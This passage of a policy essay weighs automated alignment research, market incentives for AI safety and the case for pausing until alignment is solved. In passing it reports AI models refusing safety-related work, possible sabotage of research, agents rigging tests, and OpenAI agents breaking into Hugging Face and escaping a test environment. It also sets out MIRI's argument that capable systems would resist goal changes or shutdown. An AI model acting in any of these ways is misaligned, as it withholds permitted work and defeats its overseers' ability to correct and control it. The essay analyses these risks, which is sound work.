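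It is sensible to vary the checks by using human reviewers, models from several companies and unrelated kinds of evidence. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share some of the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from safety engineering that map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. They also propose trials in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of research and another team tries to find them. Until somebody has run such trials on a large scale, a large number of favourable AI-written papers should be treated as much weaker evidence than the number suggests.

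Another danger is that AI systems could deliberately sabotage the research, but the early evidence on this is mildly reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. Two of the models, both versions of Claude, often refused safety-related work, which is a lesser problem.

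### Starting with what can be checked

Carlsmith accepts that some alignment research is very hard to evaluate, and responds by proposing an order for the work. Some research is judged only by whether a number went up. Other research resembles normal science, where people can run an experiment or check the mathematics. The rest is conceptual, such as working out how a system unlike any that exists might behave, and people can do little except think about it. The history of philosophy suggests that people have a poor record on such questions.

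Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first, because people are fairly good at judging it. The automated researchers could then do an enormous amount of work on tools for judging the rest of the research: methods for overseeing difficult work with AI help, ways to detect scheming, and studies of whether good behaviour on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones. Anthropic chose the weak-to-strong problem partly because a method that lets a weak supervisor train a strong student might also let people train agents on tasks that people judge badly.

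This is the best version of the plan. It does not require anyone to trust an AI system's philosophy from the start, but the tools must work on cases that nobody can check, and no experiment on checkable cases can fully establish that they do. The failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 is a small example of how easily a method can stop working when its setting changes.

AI agents may also learn to do capability research before they learn to do alignment research, because capability research can usually be scored. Chen and colleagues themselves worry that automated alignment will keep improving, but more slowly than capability. Companies would then have agents building stronger systems quickly and around the clock, while alignment research still depended on people.

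Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that some capability research is also hard to judge. This difficulty will slow capability research too, and companies that want to automate any kind of science have good reason to solve it. That reassurance is limited because a mistake in alignment research may show up only after release, whereas one in capability research wastes money and shows up in the next test score. Carlsmith also fears that companies will invest too little or leave too little time, offers no clever answer to this, and concludes that holding back capabilities remains extremely important.

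### No gap between the scientist and the product

The plan is for an AI scientist to solve alignment before companies release powerful AI. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak predicts that there will be no period when the scientist exists but powerful AI has not yet been released. AI's abilities are uneven and many companies are competing, so there will be no single moment at which the scientist arrives. By the time a truly superhuman safety researcher exists, Barak expects AI to be embedded throughout society, including in uses where it could do enormous harm.

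Events so far have supported Barak's view. Companies already use AI agents to write most of their code, and customers use them on live networks, but the agents in Owen and Bye's test could not yet complete a research project from idea to result.

A supporter can reply that the plan needs no interval if each generation of AI systems helps align the next. Leike also expects a gradual transition, with safeguards that develop alongside the models. The reply is fair, but it makes automated research a faster way of fixing problems as they appear. The plan then depends on the same conditions as that approach, above all that people can see when a system is misaligned.

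Barak also doubts that there is one brilliant idea for an AI scientist to find. Safety, like computer security, will need many layers of defence, some of which must be in place beforehand. Discovering a software flaw does little good without a way to distribute the fix. Even known flaws can persist for years. Researchers knew by 1996 that MD5, a method of fingerprinting computer files, had weaknesses, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020.

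These arguments are compatible with using AI for safety research, and Barak wants it used more. But Barak would have companies spend a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power on safety research, monitoring and protective measures at all times, instead of using AI for safety first and products later.

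## The case that markets will demand safe AI

Computing power that a company uses for safety is not available for its products, so a company that followed Barak's advice could lose ground to one that ignored it. People who trust the market think the company that neglects alignment would lose ground instead if buyers prefer systems that reliably do what they are told.

### How a market makes a product safe

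Economists have long studied when competition makes ordinary goods safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies their findings to AI.

Suppose a carmaker's standard brakes carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that does $50,000 of harm. The expected harm is $50 per car, and better brakes that prevent the accident would cost $20. A buyer who knows this, and who would suffer all of the harm, should be willing to pay up to $50 extra for the better brakes. The carmaker fits them because it is profitable.

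This result is fragile. If the buyer can't tell good brakes from bad ones, the buyer won't pay extra for good ones, and the carmaker won't spend the $20. The same happens if $40 of the $50 falls on pedestrians and other drivers, because the buyer will then pay only $10 extra for brakes that cost $20 more to make. Economists call a cost that falls on people who neither make nor buy the product an externality.

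The account that Askell and colleagues give comes down to five conditions:

1. The company knows how safe its product is.
2. Buyers know too, either before they buy or because they see the harm that the product does.
3. Buyers care about safety, and will pay more for it or go elsewhere.
4. The harm falls on the buyers, or the law makes the company pay for harm to everyone else.
5. The company plans far enough ahead to worry about its reputation.

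When all five hold, companies should invest about the right amount in safety, meaning that they keep spending until another dollar of precautions would prevent less than a dollar of harm. Liability law and safety regulation exist largely to help where the conditions fail. Askell and colleagues suspect that the incentives are weaker for AI than for most products, partly because buyers can't inspect a neural network, just as they can't inspect the software that flies an airliner. Askell and colleagues also assume in their analysis that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this is true. People who work at AI companies care what their products do to the world, and that should push towards more safety.

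### Reliability as a selling point

Alignment seems to fit this pattern well, because an assistant that ignores its user's intentions is a worse assistant. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, made this point to students at Stanford's business school in an interview (McDowell, 2026). She said that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and that businesses don't ask for a Claude that makes up more facts or produces more harmful output.

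In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn 2025), her colleague Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's operations in the Americas, says that many customers choose Claude because it does what they ask. Jensen thinks this shouldn't set one product apart from another, but currently does. Dario Amodei adds that selling to businesses gives a company a reason to make its chatbot trustworthy, while selling consumers' attention to advertisers gives it a reason to make the chatbot addictive.

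Narayanan and Kapoor similarly predict, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that badly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". They expect companies to keep people in charge of AI mainly for commercial reasons, and think regulation should fill any gaps. They admit that this might not work for a very large company. If one company's agent ran almost every consumer device and destroyed everybody's data, the company's later bankruptcy would do little to make up for the harm.

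Some people who want much tighter control of AI also think that safer AI would sell better. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such control, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that distrust is the main barrier to adopting AI, so safety and productivity go together. Aguirre blames the distrust on companies building one system to do everything instead of specific tools for specific jobs. But if distrust costs the companies so many sales, it is odd that they keep building the kind of system he blames for it.

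Just after OpenAI released GPT-4, Haydn Belfield argued in *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (2023) that safety already helps AI models sell, because a company can't make money from a model it has had to withdraw. OpenAI had spent six months on safety work, and reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content and 40 per cent more likely to give factual answers. ChatGPT had passed 100 million users without OpenAI having to take it down. Meta, by contrast, withdrew its Galactica model after three days because it invented academic papers, and in 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it made racist statements.

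These cases are good evidence that a bad product can fail within days, but anyone could see what was wrong with Galactica and Tay. Belfield also describes Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which fits the argument less well. It declared its love for a journalist and then threatened him, and it ran on GPT-4, the model Belfield praised for its safety. Microsoft limited the length of conversations and kept the chatbot on the market. Belfield suggests it may have been an early version without the full safety training. If so, Microsoft had decided that releasing it early was worth the risk.

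Daniela Amodei sees a limit to the commercial argument too. She told the Stanford students that safety and revenue were entirely in step until recently, but that models now improve so quickly that "the tension is about time". Anthropic had held back its new Mythos class of models because attackers could use them to break into computer systems. Customers agreed that defence mattered but did not want to wait for the models.

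### Four companies that build self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is a comparison of four companies developing self-driving cars. Waymo, a sister company of Google, expanded cautiously, voluntarily disclosed a good deal and had the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had a worse record. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax. Critics have often accused Tesla of using its customers to test unfinished software.

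By April 2025, when the essay appeared, Waymo was ahead, Cruise was about to shut down and Uber had been forced to sell its unit. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulators' questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor left open how much its attitude to safety would hurt it. They think safety contributed to success. It probably did, but four companies are a small sample, and a better driving system would reduce crashes and attract more business even if passengers never compared safety records.

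Waymo has kept its lead since then. By September 2026 it ran commercial driverless taxis in 13 metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). Tesla now has a robotaxi service too, and for one week its cars covered more miles in Austin, Texas, than Waymo's did. But Waymo still drives seven times as many miles nationally, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). The safest of the four is therefore still the most successful, though Tesla, one of the aggressive ones, continues to grow.

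It is less clear that the punishment came from customers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, which was a regulator's decision. Yet they describe the role of regulation as "small but helpful". They may mean that officials seldom had to act because companies knew that they could, but in that case much of the pressure to be safe came from the threat of regulation.

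More recently, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove past them. Waymo said it had finished updating the software in all affected cars in November 2025. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after that, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is now reviewing whether the fix was adequate. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

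The children getting off those buses are not Waymo's customers. Like the pedestrians in the brakes example, they bear a risk that the buyer has little reason to pay to remove. Schools and a regulator pursued the problem. Waymo still opened in three more cities in September 2026, so the fault did not obviously reduce its business much.

Tesla's case is similar. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no fixed steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car met safety standards, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A petition described in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools. The evidence so far is thin, with three video links and no reported crashes, but here too the people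 most at risk are outside the car.

Buyers may learn little even about fatal crashes. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified the crashes from federal records and found that redactions limit what the public can learn from them.

Cars are a fairly easy case for market pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast them with social media, whose recommendation algorithms are also a kind of AI. Social media companies arguably paid too little attention to safety, TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more heavily on recommendations, and regulators were slow to act. When a car crashes, people can usually trace the harm to a product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Social harms are much harder to trace to a feed, and researchers still disagree about the evidence. Society has also had over a century to decide what it expects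 of carmakers, and in the early decades people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. Misalignment could be like either. A company will know whom to blame if an agent deletes its database. But if an agent rigs the test at the online shop, customers with two discount codes pay slightly too much, and the owner may never find out why some of them stopped coming back.

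### Racing to the top

Competition can also make products less safe. In a race to the bottom, each company cuts safety so that rivals who cut it don't get ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor call such races extremely common and give examples from clothing factories, meatpacking and mining. These races happen when companies can pass the costs of poor safety on to others and when consumers or workers can't judge the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor say the race goes away once regulation makes companies bear those costs.

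Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. The idea comes in part from a decision Dario Amodei made in 2022. Anthropic had just trained the first Claude, and he held it back for more safety testing, partly to avoid starting a race. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the race started anyway. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

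Amodei compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both would do better if neither did. Suppose two AI companies each earn 3 if both take care and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 4 and the careful one earns 0. Whatever its rival does, a company earns 1 more by rushing, so both rush and earn 1 each.

Now suppose customers pay a premium worth 2 to any company that takes care. If its rival takes care, a company earns 5 by taking care and 4 by rushing. If its rival rushes, it earns 2 by taking care and 1 by rushing. Taking care now earns more whatever the rival does, so neither company has to trust the other. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Perrigo that the company's "essential bet" was to show that "a safer technology makes more money".

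Besides relying on customer demand, Anthropic promised not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards. It hoped that rivals would feel pressure to promise the same and that governments would eventually make such promises binding. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies, though that doesn't show whether the companies kept to them when doing so slowed them down. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo that voluntary commitments like these could easily give way to the profit motive, and that governments should set the thresholds.

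In the example, a firm does better by being careful only because the premium of 2 is larger than the gain of 1 from rushing. The gain from rushing could be much larger. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Dziuda and co-authors in which being first brings enormous rewards. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed rather than safety, and a harmful outcome becomes more likely. If the model is right, the premium for safety in a crowded market has to be very large to outweigh the gain from rushing.

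But being first is not always so valuable. Askell and colleagues note that later entrants can build on the leader's research and learn more about the market before committing, and that these advantages may outweigh those of going first. Anthropic's history offers some support for this. The company gave up its chance to be first in 2022, yet by the summer of 2025, according to figures Kahn reports, it was earning slightly more than OpenAI from selling other businesses direct access to its models. That doesn't establish that customers paid for safety, since many chose Claude because it was good at writing code.

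Amodei's more recent remarks suggest that the premium is too small to pay for all of Anthropic's safety work. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports him saying in February 2026 that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder. If customers paid the full cost of that work, it would ease the pressure.

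### Markets with help from the law and the public

The best-known advocates of the market case generally argue that markets, law and public pressure together will make alignment worth paying for. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to fill the gaps that markets leave, Belfield expected American and European safety standards to arrive soon, and Anthropic wants governments to turn its promises into law. Few advocates hold the stronger view that customers and competition alone will make companies solve alignment.

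In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, made a version of this argument that relies mostly on public pressure. He asked people who want to win the race to build general AI whether they really expected society to let them deploy a system with a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, when no regulator would approve a drug with such a risk. He wrote that society was already starting to notice AI and that attention could grow very fast. In February 2020 American society hardly seemed to notice Covid, and a few weeks later the country was in lockdown. He expected the response to AI to be clumsy but intense. He argued that a company that could only say its system would "probably not" go wrong would be unable to deploy it, so even a company that cared only about winning should invest far more in alignment.

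This was more advice than forecast, because Aschenbrenner thought companies were badly neglecting the problem. The prediction that AI safety would become a mainstream concern has held up well. But limiting deployment does not prevent harm from systems that companies are still testing, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, expects customers and regulators to influence the values of future AI more than the developers' own morals do. Companies that don't offer what customers want usually lose to companies that do, and laws constrain all of them. Barnett points out that these forces already shape products such as GPT-4, and he sees no reason for them to stop when AI becomes more general. He acknowledges that a few very large companies may dominate the industry, that a government could take it over, and that developers may become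 rich enough to have great political power.

However, Barnett's argument assumes that people will have solved the technical problem of alignment. It is about whose wishes AI systems will follow once developers know how to make them follow anyone's. It may well be right about that, but it gives little reason to expect the market to solve the technical problem.

One of Aschenbrenner's readers agreed with many of the individual points but disliked the overall message. Companies have to fix problems that block a sale, and none wants to repeat Bing's threats to a journalist, so these problems need the least outside encouragement. But customers reward a system that appears to do what they want. A company can often achieve that by training on human ratings, without learning whether the model is deceiving its testers or will still behave well as it becomes more capable. The reader worried that companies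 would solve the problems that kept them from making a profit, then mistake the result for safety.

Another reader replied that Aschenbrenner was relying on governments, journalists and industry bodies, rather than ordinary customers, to demand tests that are harder to fool. That reading is fair and makes the argument much stronger. But officials would need a test that can distinguish an aligned system from a good imitation of one, and Leike calls even Anthropic's best measure very imperfect.

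If companies will pay for some alignment research anyway, public money may do more good elsewhere. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) observe that alignment work has commercial as well as safety value. They recommend that governments and other public-interest bodies specifically support work that reduces accidents or misuse.

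## The case for solving alignment first

More public money for alignment research would not settle whether companies should build more powerful systems before that research succeeds. People who consider alignment a precondition think companies should wait. They have several arguments, and if one fails, the others could still hold.

Most of the arguments go back to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. By 1960, a checkers program that had practiced for 10 to 20 hours could beat its programmer. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that designers were losing track of how such machines reached their conclusions, and might understand only when it was too late to intervene. For example, a factory owner who sets a machine to make as many bottles as possible may go bankrupt from unsold stock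 before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines has to grow as fast as the machines' performance. If a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to intervene, he argued, people should make sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

### One try

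Wiener also imagined a learning machine in charge of the button in a push-button war. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that developers of superintelligence can test their alignment methods only on systems too weak to do lasting harm, but the methods have to work on the first system strong enough to do it.

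*The Problem* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work, explains why that system might behave differently from the ones before it. It starts from the observation that an AI system can finish long, difficult projects only if it keeps pursuing its aim when things get in the way, much as a chess program keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does. Such a system would treat an attempt to change its goal or shut it down as another obstacle. Developers can retrain a weak system anyway, but a strong system with the wrong goal could stop them, and they could then no longer fix their mistakes by trial and error.

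Barnett and colleagues reply that there will be many stages between harmless and unstoppable. These stages would give developers practice, but some system would still be the first that could do irreparable harm, and developers would have to prepare for it using only what they had learned from less dangerous systems. This matters less if each system is only slightly more capable than the last, because most of the evidence should then carry over. But MIRI thinks many of the important problems do not appear in weaker systems. This is plausible for at least one of them, since developers can't observe whether a system would seize control if it has no realistic chance of doing so. MIRI adds that early attempts at deception are clumsy, which leads some observers to dismiss them.

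The argument shows that the first try will be partly untested, but not that it will fail. To conclude that it will fail, MIRI also needs the claim that training instils the wrong goals. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, it bases that claim on the comparison with evolution that Barnett and colleagues reject. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments act aggressively. Someone who thinks training works much better than evolution can reject that figure and still accept that there is only one try.

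### Catching up

Even developers who get many tries need time to learn from each one. Suppose a company builds a new generation of AI every six months, and researchers need a year to understand each generation well enough to align it. After two years the company has built four generations and the researchers understand two. After four years it has built eight and they understand four, so the gap has doubled.

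Progress can also be much faster than this. MIRI gives the example of Go, where AI went within a year from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the best. People can be slow even to notice that something is wrong. The office of Senator Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), points out that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach, in which more than 1,000 of its agents had sent one another tens of thousands of messages.

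Institutions take even longer to build. Legislators have to create a regulator, which has to hire people who understand the technology, write rules and learn to enforce them.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even allowing for companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Dario Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, but the group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

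Nobody knows how long alignment will take, so the estimate of many years is a judgement. Automated alignment research could shorten the time a great deal if it works, but the AI agents that do this research would also shorten the time to the next generation of AI systems.

### What waiting keeps open

A developer who waits can still build the system next year, but losing control of it would be irreversible. When more information is coming, this is a reason to wait even if building now looks worth the risk.

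Suppose a planned system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and a 10 per cent chance of being catastrophic, and two years of study would reveal which it is. Building it now carries a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. Studying it first, and building it only if it is safe, takes two years but avoids the catastrophe. The benefit comes entirely from what people learn in that time, so a two-year delay in which nobody learned anything would leave the risk at 10 per cent.

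Waiting can remove options too. People who die in the meantime lose theirs for good, and a temporary pause could become permanent. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) fears that whoever was in charge would decide "not today" each time the launch date came round, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. This could well happen, but a later generation could lift a ban that had lasted too long, whereas extinction would be irreversible.

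### A bridge that falls down is not a bridge

Stuart Russell has long compared AI to civil engineering, in which making sure a bridge stays up is part of designing it, rather than a later task for another department. His argument does not depend on superintelligence or on how fast AI improves.

Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, calls the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap because it suggests that AI systems simply arrive, like an alien spaceship, and safety researchers then have to make them safe. He wants systems that are safe by construction. One approach is to build a machine that acts for people but is explicitly uncertain about what they want. This uncertainty would give it a reason to defer to them, to leave alone what they had not asked it to change, and to let them switch it off. Another is to build a machine that only chooses the next valid step in a proof, which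 could be very useful and would have no way to lie.

Companies sometimes object that they could never make the confident safety statements that strict regulation would require, and that China would then win. Russell replies that the problem is the technology they chose. He compares them to an imaginary aviation industry that gave up on aeroplanes and bred ever larger birds instead. If the birds ate their passengers or dropped them in the ocean, the industry could hardly blame the regulator for asking for evidence that they were safe.

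The principle is sound, but Russell's alternatives are far less useful than language models. He said in 2024 that nobody was ready to tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy one of these systems instead, and he doubted that enlarging language models would lead to general intelligence. Language models have improved enormously since then. If no provably safe design ever becomes comparably useful, his argument gives us a reason not to build powerful AI, rather than a way to build it. He also goes too far in saying that systems safe by construction would need no testing. Aircraft designers build safety in from the start and still test their aircraft, because a proof of safety can fail if its assumptions about the world are wrong.

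### The arithmetic of delay

None of these arguments establishes how long to wait. Waiting is worthwhile when the risk it removes, multiplied by the value at stake, exceeds the benefits lost in the meantime.

Suppose that launching a superintelligence today has a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that five more years of work would cut this to 4 per cent. Waiting would save an average of 480 million lives by removing 6 percentage points of risk. But about 62 million people die every year, and if the superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, a five-year delay would let about 155 million people die. Waiting is still better in this case. If five years of work removed only 1 percentage point of risk, waiting would save 80 million lives on average, while nearly twice as many people would die because of the delay. The two effects balance when the work removes about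 2 percentage points.

Bostrom does a similar calculation in years of life. He thinks building superintelligence is like a dangerous operation for a heart patient, who has to decide whether and when to have it. Others compare it to Russian roulette, but he thinks that comparison is wrong because humanity is already dying.

He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise that average to about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised the average remaining life only to 60 years, the risk would have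 to be below 33 per cent.

Few people who want alignment first propose waiting forever, so Bostrom also asks how long a delay would be best. In his basic model, safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
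|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

These figures follow from a rule for when to launch. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of dying today (1/40, or 2.5 per cent), *m*₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the launch risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*). If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, *r* is about 0.105 and this threshold is roughly 19 per cent. At that point, another year of safety work would cut the launch risk by about 2 percentage points, but about 2 per cent of people would die during the year who could otherwise have lived on. A starting risk of 20 per cent is just above the threshold, so it justifies waiting only eight months.

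The recommendation to launch with a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone depends largely on a simplification. The model assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year, but Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day gives 62 million. Most people alive are fairly young and will die decades from now, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model assumes. With the real death rate in the same formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent. Starting from a 20 per cent risk, the wait becomes about eleven years, or slightly less because people would age in the meantime.

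When Bostrom makes the model more realistic in other ways, most of the recommended waits remain modest. Valuing future years less tends to lengthen the wait, and expecting a better quality of life after launch shortens it. He also finds that people have good reason to disagree, because those who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. But the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for acceleration in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent".

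Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, which is the most important limit of his analysis. He says that this leaves out other important factors, and that the paper does not by itself support any policy. If future generations count, extinction is far worse than the deaths of those now living, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays could then be worthwhile. But humanity faces other dangers while it waits. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than that, which is a reason not to leave the decision to whoever is building the system.

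Some of the benefits may not require superintelligence. If more limited AI helped to find a treatment that slowed ageing, fewer people would die during the wait. Bostrom calculates that if the rate of age-related decline were about to fall by 90 per cent, a 50-year wait could do less harm than a ten-year wait would at the current rate.

### What would have to wait

Alignment could be a precondition for several different steps, and the choice matters a good deal:

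- **Release.** Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports that Russell wants developers to prove an AI product safe before deploying it, as they must with other high-stakes technologies. This would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face during a test.
- **Use inside the company.** A rule at this step would cover such agents, along with systems that do AI research for the company and may never reach a customer.
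- **Training.** A rule here would stop the dangerous system from existing. But developers would have to predict how it would behave from weaker ones, which brings back the problem of having one try.
- **Superintelligence only.** Companies could carry on with everything short of it, provided that somebody could say where it begins.

The best-known demand concerns only superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories included the AI pioneers Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so (full text in Hardin, *Prominent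 Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. In the institute's own poll, 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that goes further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Only the pause sets a precondition for development, because the bill's summary gives no circumstances in which the ban would end.

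The bill would also cover less capable AI than the Statement does. The Future of Life Institute defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The bill would cover AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might argue that some current systems qualify. The bill has not become law, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support it would get.

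The AI Futures Project would stop earlier, at AI research and development. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. The aim is that nobody builds an existentially dangerous system until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban that also covers computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms.

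### Objections to waiting

All of these proposals require someone to decide when alignment is solved, but there is no agreed test for this. The Statement leaves the decision to a scientific consensus without saying how much disagreement that consensus could include. Lifland concedes that, given the state of risk assessment, governments would have to make contested judgement calls about which systems to block, but would still rather have governments make them than companies.

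Safety tests like those in one of Bostrom's models can rule out terrible systems without being able to certify good ones. In the model, a system with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 90 per cent of the time, and a system with a 20 per cent chance passes 80 per cent of the time. If a developer has one of these two systems and initially thinks each equally likely, five passes in a row raise the probability that it is the safer one from 50 to only 64 per cent. A system with a 95 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe would almost certainly fail at least one of the five tests.

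Russell agrees that a general test of safety is too vague to define, and proposes red lines instead. Developers would have to show in advance that their systems will not copy themselves without permission, break into other computers or help terrorists make biological weapons. OpenAI's agents broke into other computers two years after he proposed that red line, so the lines are at least relevant. But a system could stay within all of them and still be misaligned in other ways. If no test is good enough, the problem is at least as serious for people who plan to fix faults later, because they also need to know whether a fix has worked.

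Another objection is that researchers need access to a powerful system to learn how to align it. Bostrom expects safety work to progress unusually fast for the first weeks or months after such a system exists, then more slowly for about a year. Researchers could run the system in a restricted environment, probe its weaknesses and use it to help with their work. He would therefore move quickly towards general AI and pause just before full deployment, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

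This is a good argument against pausing too early, and it suggests that a precondition on release may be more useful than one on training. But the burst of progress is an assumption of the model. That progress also requires a system that is safe enough to study, which is what the researchers are trying to establish. A system that can break out of its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did, is dangerous to study.

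Rivals are the hardest problem for the case for solving alignment first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on those who think powerful AI can't be built safely, whereas requiring alignment to be solved first would put it on Anthropic.

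His worry about rivals is reasonable. If a careful company stops when its system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless one launches a year later at 20 per cent, the pause has doubled the risk. Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. Governments might exempt military projects, countries might cheat in secret, or hardware might keep improving so that progress would be explosive once the pause ended. He thinks the least risky option is for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates current leads at a few months. If Lifland is right that alignment needs many years, no company or country has a long enough lead to solve it.

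That is why most people who want a long pause want an international one. Leaders of AI companies have sometimes sounded open to this. According to a Sanders press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it, and Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms.

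Amodei and Lifland agree more than their language suggests. Both want talks with China and slower development. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. They disagree mainly about what to do during the talks. Lifland thinks that stopping first would show China that the United States was serious, whereas Amodei would keep building, but more slowly.

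## Do failures show themselves in time to be corrected?

Building AI more slowly, as Amodei proposes, makes it safer only if developers use the extra time to find and fix faults. People who would defer alignment expect faults to appear while systems are still weak, and the fixes to keep working in stronger ones. Those who want alignment solved first agree about most faults, but expect a few serious ones to stay hidden until a system is powerful, or to return in stronger models despite being fixed earlier.

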